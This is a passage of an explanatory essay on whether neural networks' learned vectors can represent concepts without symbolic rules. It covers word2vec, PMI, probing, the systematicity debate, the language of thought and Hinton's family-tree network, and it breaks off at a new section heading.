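# Distributed representations and word-embedding analogies: can machines represent concepts without explicit logical rules?

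## Symbols, vectors and learned word representations

A distributed representation stores a concept as a pattern of numbers over many simple units, each of which also helps represent many other concepts. Neural networks, including the language models behind today's chatbots, store what they learn this way. From the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, most artificial intelligence researchers instead built programs out of symbols and logical rules that people could read.

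In the 1980s, researchers began to argue openly about whether patterns of numbers can do what symbols do. Researchers added to the debate in 2013 when they found that they could answer some analogy questions by adding and subtracting the numbers that a network had learned for words. For example, king − man + woman comes out close to queen, although no one had written rules about kings or women into the network.

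### Symbols and rules

A symbol is a discrete token, such as MOTHER, that a system handles by its form alone. An explicit rule is a stored statement with variables, and it applies to anything that fills them. For example, a program might store the rule "if Y is X's mother and Z is Y's husband, Z is X's father", along with the facts that Colin's mother is Victoria and Victoria's husband is James. The program searches its facts for a match to the rule's first condition, which sets X to Colin and Y to Victoria. It then searches for Victoria's husband, which sets Z to James. Finally, it adds to its store the fact that Colin's father is James.

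X, Y and Z are the variables. Binding means recording which person fills which variable. Without it, the program could not tell "Colin's father is James" from "James's father is Colin". The procedure doesn't depend on what a mother is, so an engineer could replace MOTHER with G0017 throughout and every conclusion would still follow. The rule also works for a new person as soon as someone enters the two facts. But it is rigid. If Z is a stepfather, the program draws a false conclusion until someone writes in an exception. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, diagnosed blood infections with about 450 if-then rules, all of which people had to work out and enter.

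### Local and distributed codes

A neural network has units with activity levels, and connections of varying strength between them. The simplest way to represent concepts in a network is to give each concept its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of the 1986 collection *Parallel Distributed Processing*. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps to represent many concepts. Ten on/off units can represent ten concepts in a local code, but they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of activity. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) proposed the same idea for networks that learn their patterns.

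Distributed representations are economical, and they also extend what a network learns about one item to similar items. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. It does so by changing the strength of the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". The pattern for "gorilla" shares many of those units, so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, the corrections change the connections from the units that all apes share, and the fact about onions becomes tied to the units that distinguish chimpanzees. In a local code, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't affect the gorilla unit, so the designer has to add a separate process to carry the fact across. The drawback of shared units is that when items are unrelated, learning about one can interfere with what the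 network has learned about another.

Hinton and colleagues also worked out how precise such a code can be. Let each unit respond to a round zone in a space of possible features, and let the zones overlap. As a point moves through the space, its code changes every time it crosses the edge of a zone, and bigger zones mean more crossings. With $n$ units, zones of radius $r$ and a space of $k$ dimensions, accuracy grows as

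$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}.$$

Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, even though each unit is less precise. This gain holds only while few features are present at once, and it is useful only where neighbouring features should have similar effects.

The hard part is binding, which means keeping track of which values belong together. If one group of units codes a dot's horizontal position and another codes its vertical position, a single dot causes no trouble. Two dots switch on two units in each group, and the activity doesn't show which horizontal value goes with which vertical one. A separate unit for every combination would solve this, but the number of units grows very fast with the number of dimensions. Binding was easy in the father rule because a computer can keep each pair of values in one record.

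### Vectors and similarity

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and a pattern of activity over a group of units is one. An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a word or other item. To compare two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results, which gives the dot product $a \cdot b$. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

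The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, three invented embeddings might be cat = (2, 1, 0), dog = (1, 2, 0) and car = (0, 1, 2), each with length √5. The dot product of cat and dog is 2·1 + 1·2 + 0·0 = 4, so their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. The dot product of cat and car is 1, so their cosine is 0.2. Doubling every number in dog would double its dot product with cat but leave the cosine at 0.8, so researchers usually prefer the cosine when they care about direction and not size.

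The difference between two embeddings is called an offset. For example, dog − cat is (−1, 1, 0). Analogy arithmetic uses offsets to complete "a is to b as c is to ?" with the word whose vector is nearest to b − a + c. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, and a single entry rarely has an identifiable meaning.

### Meaning from context

The numbers in a word's vector are usually learned from the contexts in which the word occurs, an idea that goes back to two linguists. Zellig Harris argued in *Distributional Structure* (1954) that differences in meaning go along with differences in context. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps." "Tea" and "coffee", for example, both occur near "cup", "drink" and "hot", so a program can identify them as similar from their neighbouring words alone. Context is only a rough guide to meaning, however, because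 opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also occur in much the same contexts.

To use it, one needs counts. A program moves through a large body of text and, for each word $i$, notes every word $j$ within a few places of it. The number of times the pair turns up is its co-occurrence count. Raw counts favour common words, so researchers compare them with chance, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

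$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

Here $P(i,j)$ is the share of all recorded pairs that consist of $i$ and $j$, $P(i)$ is the share with $i$ as the first word, and $P(j)$ is the share with $j$ as the second. Suppose a text yields 1,000,000 pairs, with "coffee" as the first word in 1,000, "drink" as the second word in 2,000, and the two together in 60. By chance, we would expect 0.001 × 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 2 joint pairs. The observed count is 30 times that, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 30, or about 3.4. Now suppose "the" is the second word in 60,000 pairs and also occurs with "coffee" in 60. We would expect exactly 60 by chance, so the PMI is 0, even though the raw count is the same as for "coffee" and "drink".

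PMI is unreliable for rare pairs. Among a million pairs, two words that each occur only once, in the same pair, score the logarithm of a million, about 13.8, based on a single sentence. A pair that never occurs scores minus infinity, and researchers often replace negative values with zero. Still, a word's row of PMI values is already a vector for that word, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary.

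### How word2vec learns its vectors

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, skips the table of counts and learns short vectors directly from text. In its skip-gram version the training task is to predict the neighbours of a word. Predicting over a whole vocabulary is slow, so the researchers replaced the task with an easier one, negative sampling, in which the model only has to tell real neighbours from random words. Every word has two vectors, one for its role as the centre word ($w$) and one for its role as a neighbour ($c$), and all of them start near zero with random values. Training then repeats these steps:

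1. Take a pair from the text. In "she drank hot coffee slowly", with a window of two words on either side, the centre word "coffee" gives the pairs coffee–drank, coffee–hot and coffee–slowly.
2. For each real pair, draw $k$ random words as negatives, say "parliament" and "gravel" for coffee–hot. Mikolov and colleagues drew words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so that a word 16 times as common as another comes up only 8 times as often. They suggested 5 to 20 negatives for small collections of text and 2 to 5 for large ones.
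3. Score the pairs. The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a dot product into a number between 0 and 1, the model's estimate that a pair is real. The quantity to increase is

$$\log\sigma(w\cdot c)+\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-w\cdot c_m),$$

where $c$ belongs to the real neighbour and each $c_m$ to a negative. It is high when the real pair has a large dot product and the false pairs have strongly negative ones.

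4. Move the vectors a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that increases this quantity. For the centre word the step is

$$w \leftarrow w+\eta\Big[(1-\sigma(w\cdot c))\,c-\sum_{m=1}^{k}\sigma(w\cdot c_m)\,c_m\Big].$$

The real neighbour's vector moves towards $w$ by the same logic, and the vectors of the negatives move away.

The size of each move depends on how wrong the estimate was. Suppose $w$ = (1, 0), the real neighbour $c$ = (0, 1), a single negative $c_1$ = (1, 0), and $\eta$ = 0.1. The model initially estimates 0.50 for the real pair and 0.73 for the false pair, although the real pair should have the higher estimate. One update moves $w$ to about (0.93, 0.05), $c$ to (0.05, 1) and $c_1$ to (0.93, 0), which changes the estimates to 0.52 and 0.70. Millions of these updates over a large body of text produce the embeddings.

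The vectors for "coffee" and "tea" end up close because training pushes both to score high with the same neighbours, such as "cup" and "hot", and low with much the same negatives. The procedure never compares the two words with each other. Its objective is also closely related mathematically to PMI, although the program never computes a PMI value. One limitation is that the method gives each spelling a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a business that lends money.

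### Looking inside a transformer

The transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, removes that limitation. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up an embedding for each, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets every position draw in information from other positions, with weights that depend on how well a "query" vector at one place matches a "key" vector at another. A small feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the result at layer $\ell$, with normalisation steps left out, as

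$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the running vector just after attention has added its part. An activation is the vector that a network computes at some layer for a given input, and by the middle layers the activation at "bank" can reflect whether the sentence mentioned a river.

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a group of units represents *cat* by training a classifier to distinguish the activity caused by pictures of cats from the activity caused by other pictures. A basic probe like this detects a concept, such as *cat*, but not a proposition, such as *the cat sat on the mat*. Most probes are linear, which means they take the dot product of the activations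 with a direction in activation space. It is better to keep probes simple because a complicated one may compute the property from unrelated traces, in which case its success doesn't show that the network represents the property.

Even a simple probe shows only that information is present. To learn whether the network uses it, researchers turn to interventions: they change an activation or a component and observe how the output changes. One method, amnesic probing, removes from the activation $h$ whatever lies along the probe's direction $w$:

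$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

If $h$ = (2, 1, 0) and $w$ = (0, 1, 0), the result is (2, 0, 0). Another method, activation patching, runs the network on two inputs that differ in some property and copies part of an activation from one run into the other. If the output shifts in the expected direction, the copied part held information that the network uses. Barez and colleagues point out that a null result is harder to interpret, since the network may hold the same information in a second place and produce the same output.

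### Three tests of representation

In machine learning, people often call any internal vector a "representation", which makes the claim that networks represent concepts true by definition. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes a stricter notion from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns it into three tests: whether the internal state carries information about a property, whether the system uses that information for its task, and whether the state can be wrong.

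If a probe can predict a property from the activations on inputs outside its training set, the activations contain information about that property. The probe's average loss on those inputs gives a lower bound on how much. For example, a property with two equally likely values has 1 bit of uncertainty, so if the probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations contain at least 0.8 bits of information about it.

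To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers intervene to reduce that information while leaving everything else alone. If the model was using it, the output should get worse in the way that losing that information would predict. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If someone erases the information about singular and plural and the model then splits 50–50, the result supports the claim that the model was using it. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not, even if the model did worse at its task, because it would still favor the singular verb. It is difficult to change only one property, because one vector carries many at once. An intervention aimed at number might also scramble the information about sentence structure, so Harding asks researchers to check with further probes that other properties have survived.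 No experiment can check all of them, so evidence for use comes in degrees.

The last test concerns error. Harding imagines that BERT, an early transformer, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the mistake to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, the researcher shifts the activation towards "noun" and changes nothing else. If the explanation is right, BERT should now rate the sentence as more likely to be grammatical.

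*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses the possibility of error to distinguish representation from information. A rock warmed by the sun carries information about temperature, just as a thermometer does, and information in this sense is always true. A natural reply is that only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature, so only the thermometer can get it wrong. *Use and usability* (2026) instead explains misrepresentation through the format that the rest of a system can use. If later stages can only read information linearly, even the best linear reading will make some mistakes, and those may count as misrepresentations. The paper also supports the test for use, because a state that cannot influence anything downstream has no part in producing behaviour, however much an outside observer could decode from it.

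*Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same condition on information as Harding and a closely related one on use, but drops the third test, misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which a general theory should avoid. The second objection has some merit. Harding stipulates the task, which sets aside whether a language model's states refer to anything outside text, and offers the three criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. The third test is still useful for experiments because it distinguishes a mistake that starts in a wrong internal state from one that arises later in the computation.

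A vector could pass all three tests for the property "noun" and still contain nothing that works as X does in the father rule. This raises the question of whether learned vectors are enough to represent concepts, or whether a system also needs symbols and rules, or something that serves the same function. On the classical view, concepts require symbols and rules that operate on how those symbols are combined. On the connectionist view, learned vectors are enough, and rules are approximate descriptions of what networks do. On the structured-vector view, concepts are vectors, but those vectors have symbol-like structure that the network uses.

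## The view that concepts need symbols and rules

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) stated the classical view boldly: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They meant this as a scientific hypothesis, based on their experience of building programs during twenty years of joint work on artificial intelligence.

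Newell and Simon defined symbols as physical patterns that a system can combine into larger expressions. The system has processes that create, change, copy and destroy these expressions. An expression designates an object if it lets the system affect the object or act in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out. In the program with the father rule, COLIN designates a person, and the stored rule designates a search that the program performs when it reads the rule. Newell and Simon also required that a symbol can stand for anything and that the system can hold an essentially unlimited number of expressions.

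"Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to act with the same scope of intelligence as a human. "Necessary" matters more for neural networks, because it means that anyone who analyses a generally intelligent system will find a symbol system. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which doctors use to decide what kind of cause to look for even though many diseases have other causes. The comparison is a little awkward, since a single intelligent system without symbols would refute the claim that symbols are necessary. Newell and Simon accepted that the hypothesis could be false.

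The classical view is hard to test on neural networks because most of them run on ordinary computers, which are already symbol systems. But the computer's symbols stand for connection strengths and memory locations, while the view is about symbols for things like mothers and husbands. Anyone testing it therefore has to say which level of the system the claim is about.

### Thoughts with parts

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn considered the mind only at the level of states that represent something in the world. They argued that thoughts could still work like symbols even if the neurons that support them form a network.

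Fodor and Pylyshyn defined the classical view by two claims. The first is that mental representations have parts, and that the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they combine. The second is that mental processes depend on this structure. For example, one process can take any representation of the form P&Q and produce P.

To illustrate the difference, they described two machines that both infer A from A&B. The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The same mechanism lets it infer C from C&D. The other machine is a network with one node labelled "A&B" and another labelled "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The label "A&B" contains an "A", but the node does not, and swapping the labels would not change how the network runs. To infer C from C&D, the network needs another pair of nodes and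 another connection.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that spreading a representation over many units doesn't give it parts in the way a sentence has parts. A pattern can cover a thousand units without any piece of it meaning anything. Even pieces that have meanings may not be parts in this sense. For example, a connectionist might represent CUP as a set of features that includes "has a handle". That feature helps define a cup, but it isn't a part in the way "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary".

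Adding features for roles, so that the thought that John loves Mary becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, works for one fact but not for two. The set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient} fits both "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". This is the same binding problem as with the two dots. A designer could add a feature for "agent of a loving of Mary", and another for every similar case, but would then need roughly as many features as English has sentences.

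Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of the classical view requires structured symbols and processes that respond to their structure. Stored rules are one way to get such processes, but the definition doesn't require them. An engineer can wire the step from P&Q to P into a classical machine without storing any statement of the rule.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument for this view begins with productivity, the ability of people with finite brains to understand indefinitely many sentences and think indefinitely many thoughts. The usual explanation is recursion, which builds large expressions out of smaller ones of the same kind. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, doubted that this ability is central to human thought, because people get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered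 that people easily understand the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, which is also recursive. They thought Rumelhart and McClelland's example is hard because it strains limited resources such as memory. But a critic can still reject the premise of productivity, since nobody ever produces an unlimited number of sentences, so Fodor and Pylyshyn also gave an argument that doesn't depend on it.

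The new premise was systematicity, meaning, for example, that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker has this gap. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals, though they admitted that this was an empirical bet. They thought it would be odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

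Structure explains the pattern. If a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, then the noun phrases "John" and "the girl" and the transitive verb "loves" can make "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John" and even "John loves John". The words also have to mean much the same thing in each sentence. They don't in idioms, which is why knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with "kicked the bucket". If thoughts have recurring parts in the same way, a mind that can form one of these thoughts has what it needs to form the others. There would be no reason to expect this if every thought were a single node without parts.

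Connectionists then face a dilemma, because their networks can't explain systematicity without structured representations, but networks that have such representations are symbol systems at the level that matters. In that case, connectionism only describes how a brain implements thought, much as a circuit diagram describes how a computer runs a program. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994), which disputes the argument, explains that this second option is unwelcome because a theory of implementation would not be informative about cognition.

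Other critics questioned whether connectionists had given up structure at all. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to many attempts to represent structure in networks and concluded that structure could not be the main point of disagreement. One such attempt, the tensor product, stores roles and fillers in a vector without keeping them as separate parts, so it may avoid both sides of the dilemma.

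The argument also proves less than it seems to, because symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity. A programmer could write a symbol system that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". A classical theorist has to add the assumption that the mind's grammar treats "John" and "the girl" as the same kind of phrase. A connectionist can add an assumption too, for example that training on enough varied sentences leads a network to treat the two alike. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks do this.

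### Variables and new items

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus used the identity function, $f(x)=x$, on binary numbers as a simple case in which a network should fail. Suppose someone sees only even numbers, such as 0010 → 0010, 1010 → 1010 and 0110 → 0110, and then has to complete 1111 → ?. Most people would answer 1111. They seem to have formed the rule "the output is the same as the input", in which "the input" is a variable that can take any value, including one they have never seen.

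Now consider a simple network with one input unit and one output unit for each of the four digits, trained on all eight even numbers from 0000 to 1110. After each example, training changes the connection from input $j$ to output $i$ by

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,(t_i-o_i)\,x_j,$$

where $t_i$ is the correct output, $o_i$ is the network's output, $x_j$ is the input and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Every even binary number ends in 0. The last input is therefore always 0, so the connections leading from it never change. The correct value of the last output is also always 0, so training pushes that output towards 0 whatever the other digits are. Given 1111, the network copies the first three digits and answers 1110. It learns each output digit separately, so what it has learned about copying the first digit doesn't carry over to the last.

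The answer 1110 fits the examples as well as 1111 does, so it isn't illogical. Marcus argues that people generalise to 1111 because they have rules over variables. A designer could make the network answer 1111 by having all four digits share the same connection strengths. On Marcus's view, this would build the variable into the network, so it would be another case of implementing a symbol system.

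Infants seem to generalise like this too. In a 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds listened to syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga" and could then tell that pattern from others, even when the syllables were new to them. Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) report in *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models* that the infants needed only 16 examples, each heard three times, while connectionist models required orders of magnitude more exposures.

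These results are stronger evidence against the networks of that time than against current ones. Marcus's example depends on each digit having its own connections. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so the calculation doesn't directly apply to it.

### The modern language of thought

Fodor called the mind's system of structured symbols a language of thought. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, defend the idea in a different way from Fodor and Pylyshyn. They mostly leave systematicity aside and collect evidence from psychology that minds use representations of this kind. They also accept that minds may use images, maps and even something like deep neural networks. They list six properties of a language of thought:

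| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | One can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and keep the rest. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape. |
| Role-filler independence | "John" is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the role of agent is the same whoever fills it. |
| Predicate–argument structure | Applying "smokes" to "John" produces something that can be true or false. |
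| Logical operators | There are separate symbols for NOT, AND, OR and IF, which combine with other symbols. |
| Inferential promiscuity | The mind can use the representations in inference automatically, without help from a natural language such as English. |
| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for bottles in general, without any particular shape or colour. |

A system might lack some of these properties and still count as a language of thought. But Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect them to occur together, so finding one makes the others more likely. Evidence could therefore count against the hypothesis if researchers found the properties scattered among unrelated systems.

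The evidence comes from research on vision, infants, animals, people's quick, intuitive judgements and computer models of learning. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues chose several of these areas because they seem unlike language, which makes them a harder test. Among the work they cite, Brady and colleagues (2013) found that people forget different details of a remembered object independently, as one would expect if memory stores the details as discrete constituents. Ferrigno and colleagues (2021) studied whether monkeys can reason from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". For example, an animal that knows one of two cups contains food and sees that the first is empty might conclude that the food is in the second. In the simplest such test, however, an animal could succeed just by avoiding empty cups, so what the result shows depends on how well the experimenters rule this out.

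The journal published 30 commentaries with the article. Some supported it. Hartshorne and his co-authors agreed that language-like representations are part of the best account of the mind, but argued that researchers can't understand them in isolation. Another commentary, *Language of thought hypothesis*, called the hypothesis wrong but sometimes useful. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues gave their reply to the critics a more modest title than the article's, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023).

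This evidence from humans and other animals makes it more plausible that structured symbols are a good way to build a mind. It doesn't show that they are the only way, so it doesn't establish Newell and Simon's claim that symbols are necessary.

### Similarity without structure

Supporters of the classical view accept that word vectors are useful, but they object that vectors capture how similar things are and not how they are related. For example, adding the embeddings of "John", "hit" and "Mary" gives the same total as adding those of "Mary", "hit" and "John", so the sum can't show who hit whom.

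Forbus and colleagues compare vectors with structure-mapping, a theory of analogy that the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983. Their program matches two descriptions relation by relation. Suppose the first description contains the facts that Colin's mother is Victoria and Victoria's husband is James, and that together these imply Colin's father is James. The second contains only the facts that Anna's mother is Ruth and Ruth's husband is Paul. The program pairs Colin with Anna, Victoria with Ruth and James with Paul, and then suggests that Anna's father is Paul. It needs only one structured example to do this, not a rule with variables. The dot product of two feature vectors would measure how similar the families are, but it would not pair up the people or suggest who Anna's father is.

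Systems trained on word vectors can also appear to have learned a relation when they have learned something simpler. Some researchers had claimed that such systems could learn facts of the form "X is a Y", such as "a cat is an animal". Forbus and colleagues cite a study by Levy and colleagues (2015), which tested nine ways of representing words on five datasets and found that the systems had instead learned which words make good category names, regardless of X. Such a system may accept "a cat is an animal" only because "animal" is a typical category name.

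Forbus and colleagues also argued that vectors would need too many entries. They worked with a database of common knowledge that has over 118,000 attributes, 23,550 relations between two things and 4,786 relations among three. A physics problem in their experiments involved 32 objects on average. With a separate entry for every possible fact about those objects, the vector would need

$$118{,}000\times 32+23{,}550\times 32^2+4{,}786\times 32^3\approx 185\text{ million}$$

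entries. Distributed representations compress this, but in 2017 none of them could handle nearly as many relations. That part of the argument has aged badly, because language models now process text about any relation that English can express. Whether they represent those relations with structure is a separate question.

Forbus and colleagues argued more convincingly that structured approaches need less data. In one task, programs had to judge whether statements such as "Barack Obama's nationality is Kenyan" were likely to be true. Liang and Forbus (2015) used a program that learned by structure-mapping and matched the best vector-based systems with orders of magnitude fewer examples. The comparison favours the structured program, though, because the data already came as relations between named things. With ordinary text, a person or program first has to extract those relations.

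One reason to join networks to symbolic components is that they have different strengths. Word vectors can detect that "bought" and "purchased" mean the same thing, which a program that requires exact matches will miss, while the symbolic part can keep track of who bought what. Watson, the IBM system that beat top players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, also combined structure with similarity. One of its components matched words through their grammatical relations and used similarity scores from WordNet, a database of word meanings, to choose between competing matches. Liang and colleagues (2016) combined structure-mapping with word2vec and achieved what were then state-of-the-art results on a test of recognising paraphrases. Forbus and colleagues left open whether people also use distributed representations or whether these are only useful engineering.

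### What the view predicts about networks

The implementation dilemma could protect the classical view from any evidence. Supporters can say that a network lacks symbols if it fails on new combinations and must have implemented them if it succeeds. To avoid this, they have to say in advance what an implementation would look like. Fodor and Pylyshyn do require that the parts of a symbol correspond to something physical in the system and that this physical structure cause the system's behaviour.

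The view predicts that networks without such structure will have gaps in what they can do. A network might correctly answer questions about "the nurse thanked the pilot" but fail on "the pilot thanked the nurse", or apply a pattern to familiar words but not to invented ones. The gaps should depend on what was common in the training data. If a network handles new combinations as reliably as familiar ones, the view predicts that researchers will find reusable parts inside it. The network should represent John the same way whether he loves or is loved, and represent his role separately. If researchers swap only the two roles in its activations, a network that has read "John loves Mary" should answer as if it had read "Mary loves John". The same intervention should work for names that the researchers did not use to find the roles.

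The classical view would be wrong about networks if a network were reliably systematic and researchers found no parts of this kind that affect its answers. Repeated failures to find them with different methods would count heavily against the view, though one failed search wouldn't be enough. Researchers might also find that a network represents John and his role as overlapping directions in one vector. Supporters of the classical view would then have to decide whether directions count as parts or whether the result favours the structured-vector view.

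## The view that learned vectors are enough

Connectionists usually make their case by training a network and examining what it has learned. In 1986, Hinton trained a small network on facts about who is whose father, aunt or nephew in two families. This tested the connectionist view on a subject that explicit rules handle well.

### The family-tree network

One family is English and the other Italian. Each has 12 people in three generations, and the two trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Hinton used 12 relations: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. Together they give 104 facts, each of which answers a question such as "Who are Colin's aunts?" Some questions have two answers, and the network has to give both.

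The network has one input unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relations. To ask about Colin's aunts, Hinton switched on the units for "Colin" and "aunt". This local code makes all pairs of people equally similar, so the input doesn't encode that Colin is English or that Charlotte is his sister. The 24 person units feed into 6 units, and the 12 relation units feed into another 6. Both groups feed into a layer of 12 units, which feeds into a layer of 6 and then into 24 output units, one for each person. With only 6 units for 24 people, the network can't give each person a separate unit, so it has to represent people as patterns of activity across those units.

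Hinton trained the network with back-propagation, a method for working out how much each connection contributes to an error. Let $y_j$ be the activity of unit $j$, $x_j$ its total input, and $w_{ji}$ the strength of the connection to it from unit $i$. The error $E$ is half the sum of the squared differences between the outputs and their correct values. Back-propagation starts at the output units and repeats three calculations, layer by layer:

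$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}=\frac{\partial E}{\partial y_j}\,y_j(1-y_j),\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}}=\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\,y_i,\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_i}=\sum_j\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\,w_{ji}.$$

The first gives the effect of a unit's total input on the error, and the second gives the effect of each connection into that unit. The third gives the effect of each unit in the layer below, where the calculation starts again. Suppose the output unit for Jennifer has an activity of 0.6 when it should be at least 0.8. The difference is −0.2, so the first calculation gives −0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.048. For a connection from a unit with activity 0.5, the second gives −0.024. The negative sign means a stronger connection would reduce the error, so training strengthens it slightly.

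Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, going through them 1,500 times. He shrank every connection by 0.2% after each change, so that only useful connections stayed strong and the result was easier to read. By the end, the network answered all 100 training questions correctly.

### What the six units encoded

The connections into the six units that represented people showed that the network had learned features Hinton had not given it. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, and most of the others ignored nationality. As a result, each English person had nearly the same pattern as their Italian counterpart, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. A second unit encoded generation, with a medium level of activity for the middle generation. Another encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to.

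None of the six units encoded the person's sex. According to Hinton, this is because each of the 12 relation words already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt is a woman whether she is Colin's or Charlotte's, so it doesn't help to know that Colin is male. One of the six relation units specialised in the sex of the answer. If Hinton had included the relation "spouse", encoding the first person's sex would have helped the network too. The features a network learns therefore depend on the questions it is trained on, and they may leave out things that people consider basic to a concept.

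Hinton didn't test how changing the activity of single units would affect the answers, but the network's information about the first person can reach its answers only through these six units.

He trained the network twice, from different random starting points, and each time tested it on the four facts he had left out. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. It couldn't have done this by learning which people tend to go together, because in training the person in each test question had appeared only with wrong answers to that question. But four cases are weak evidence, since a network that could answer only 60% of new questions would get at least three out of four right almost half the time. The test also left out less than 4% of the facts, so it doesn't show how well the network would do if trained on far fewer.

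Another limitation was that the network had no single representation of each person. It used one set of units for Colin when a question was about him and a different set when he was the answer. Hinton accepted that this looked like a serious flaw, but he argued that role-specific codes help with retrieval. For example, a code for "John as agent" is a better cue for finding the facts in which John is the agent than separate codes for "John" and "agent". He also proposed a standard code for each concept, with a mechanism to translate it into the code for each role, but he didn't build this into the family-tree network.

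### Many small inferences

Hinton described the units between the question and the answer as making "micro-inferences". For example, a unit might become active when the first person is old and the relation requires two people of the same age, as "husband" does in these families. It would then activate the feature "old" in the pattern for the answer. A micro-inference determines only one feature of the answer but helps with many questions, whereas the father rule finds a particular person by filling in its variables.

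Several micro-inferences together could find Colin's aunts. One would favour English people because Colin is English, another would favour the generation above his, and a third would favour women because the relation is "aunt". That leaves Margaret, Jennifer and Victoria. Victoria is Colin's mother, so the network would need another micro-inference that counts against her.

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton and colleagues made this into a general claim about networks. A network can apply many partly fitting rules at once, each to the degree that it is relevant, and settle on the pattern that conflicts with them least. On this account, a rule that people can write down only approximately describes what the network does. But they presented distributed representations as one way of implementing systems of symbols and rules, not as a complete replacement for them, and stressed that this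 implementation has useful properties of its own, such as automatic generalisation. They had therefore accepted part of the implementation argument two years before Fodor and Pylyshyn used it against connectionism.

Hinton and colleagues also showed that a network stores information differently from a list of rules. They trained a network to produce the meanings of 20 words from their spellings, using random patterns as the meanings. It was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one of its 20 intermediate units made errors slightly more common for several words, rather than erasing any one word. In 10,000 tests after such damage, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word. In another experiment, they disturbed the connections at random and then retrained the network on most of the words. It also improved on the words they had left out, because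 every connection helps to store every word. Since the meanings were random, these experiments are evidence about memory and not about reasoning.

### Relations as matrices

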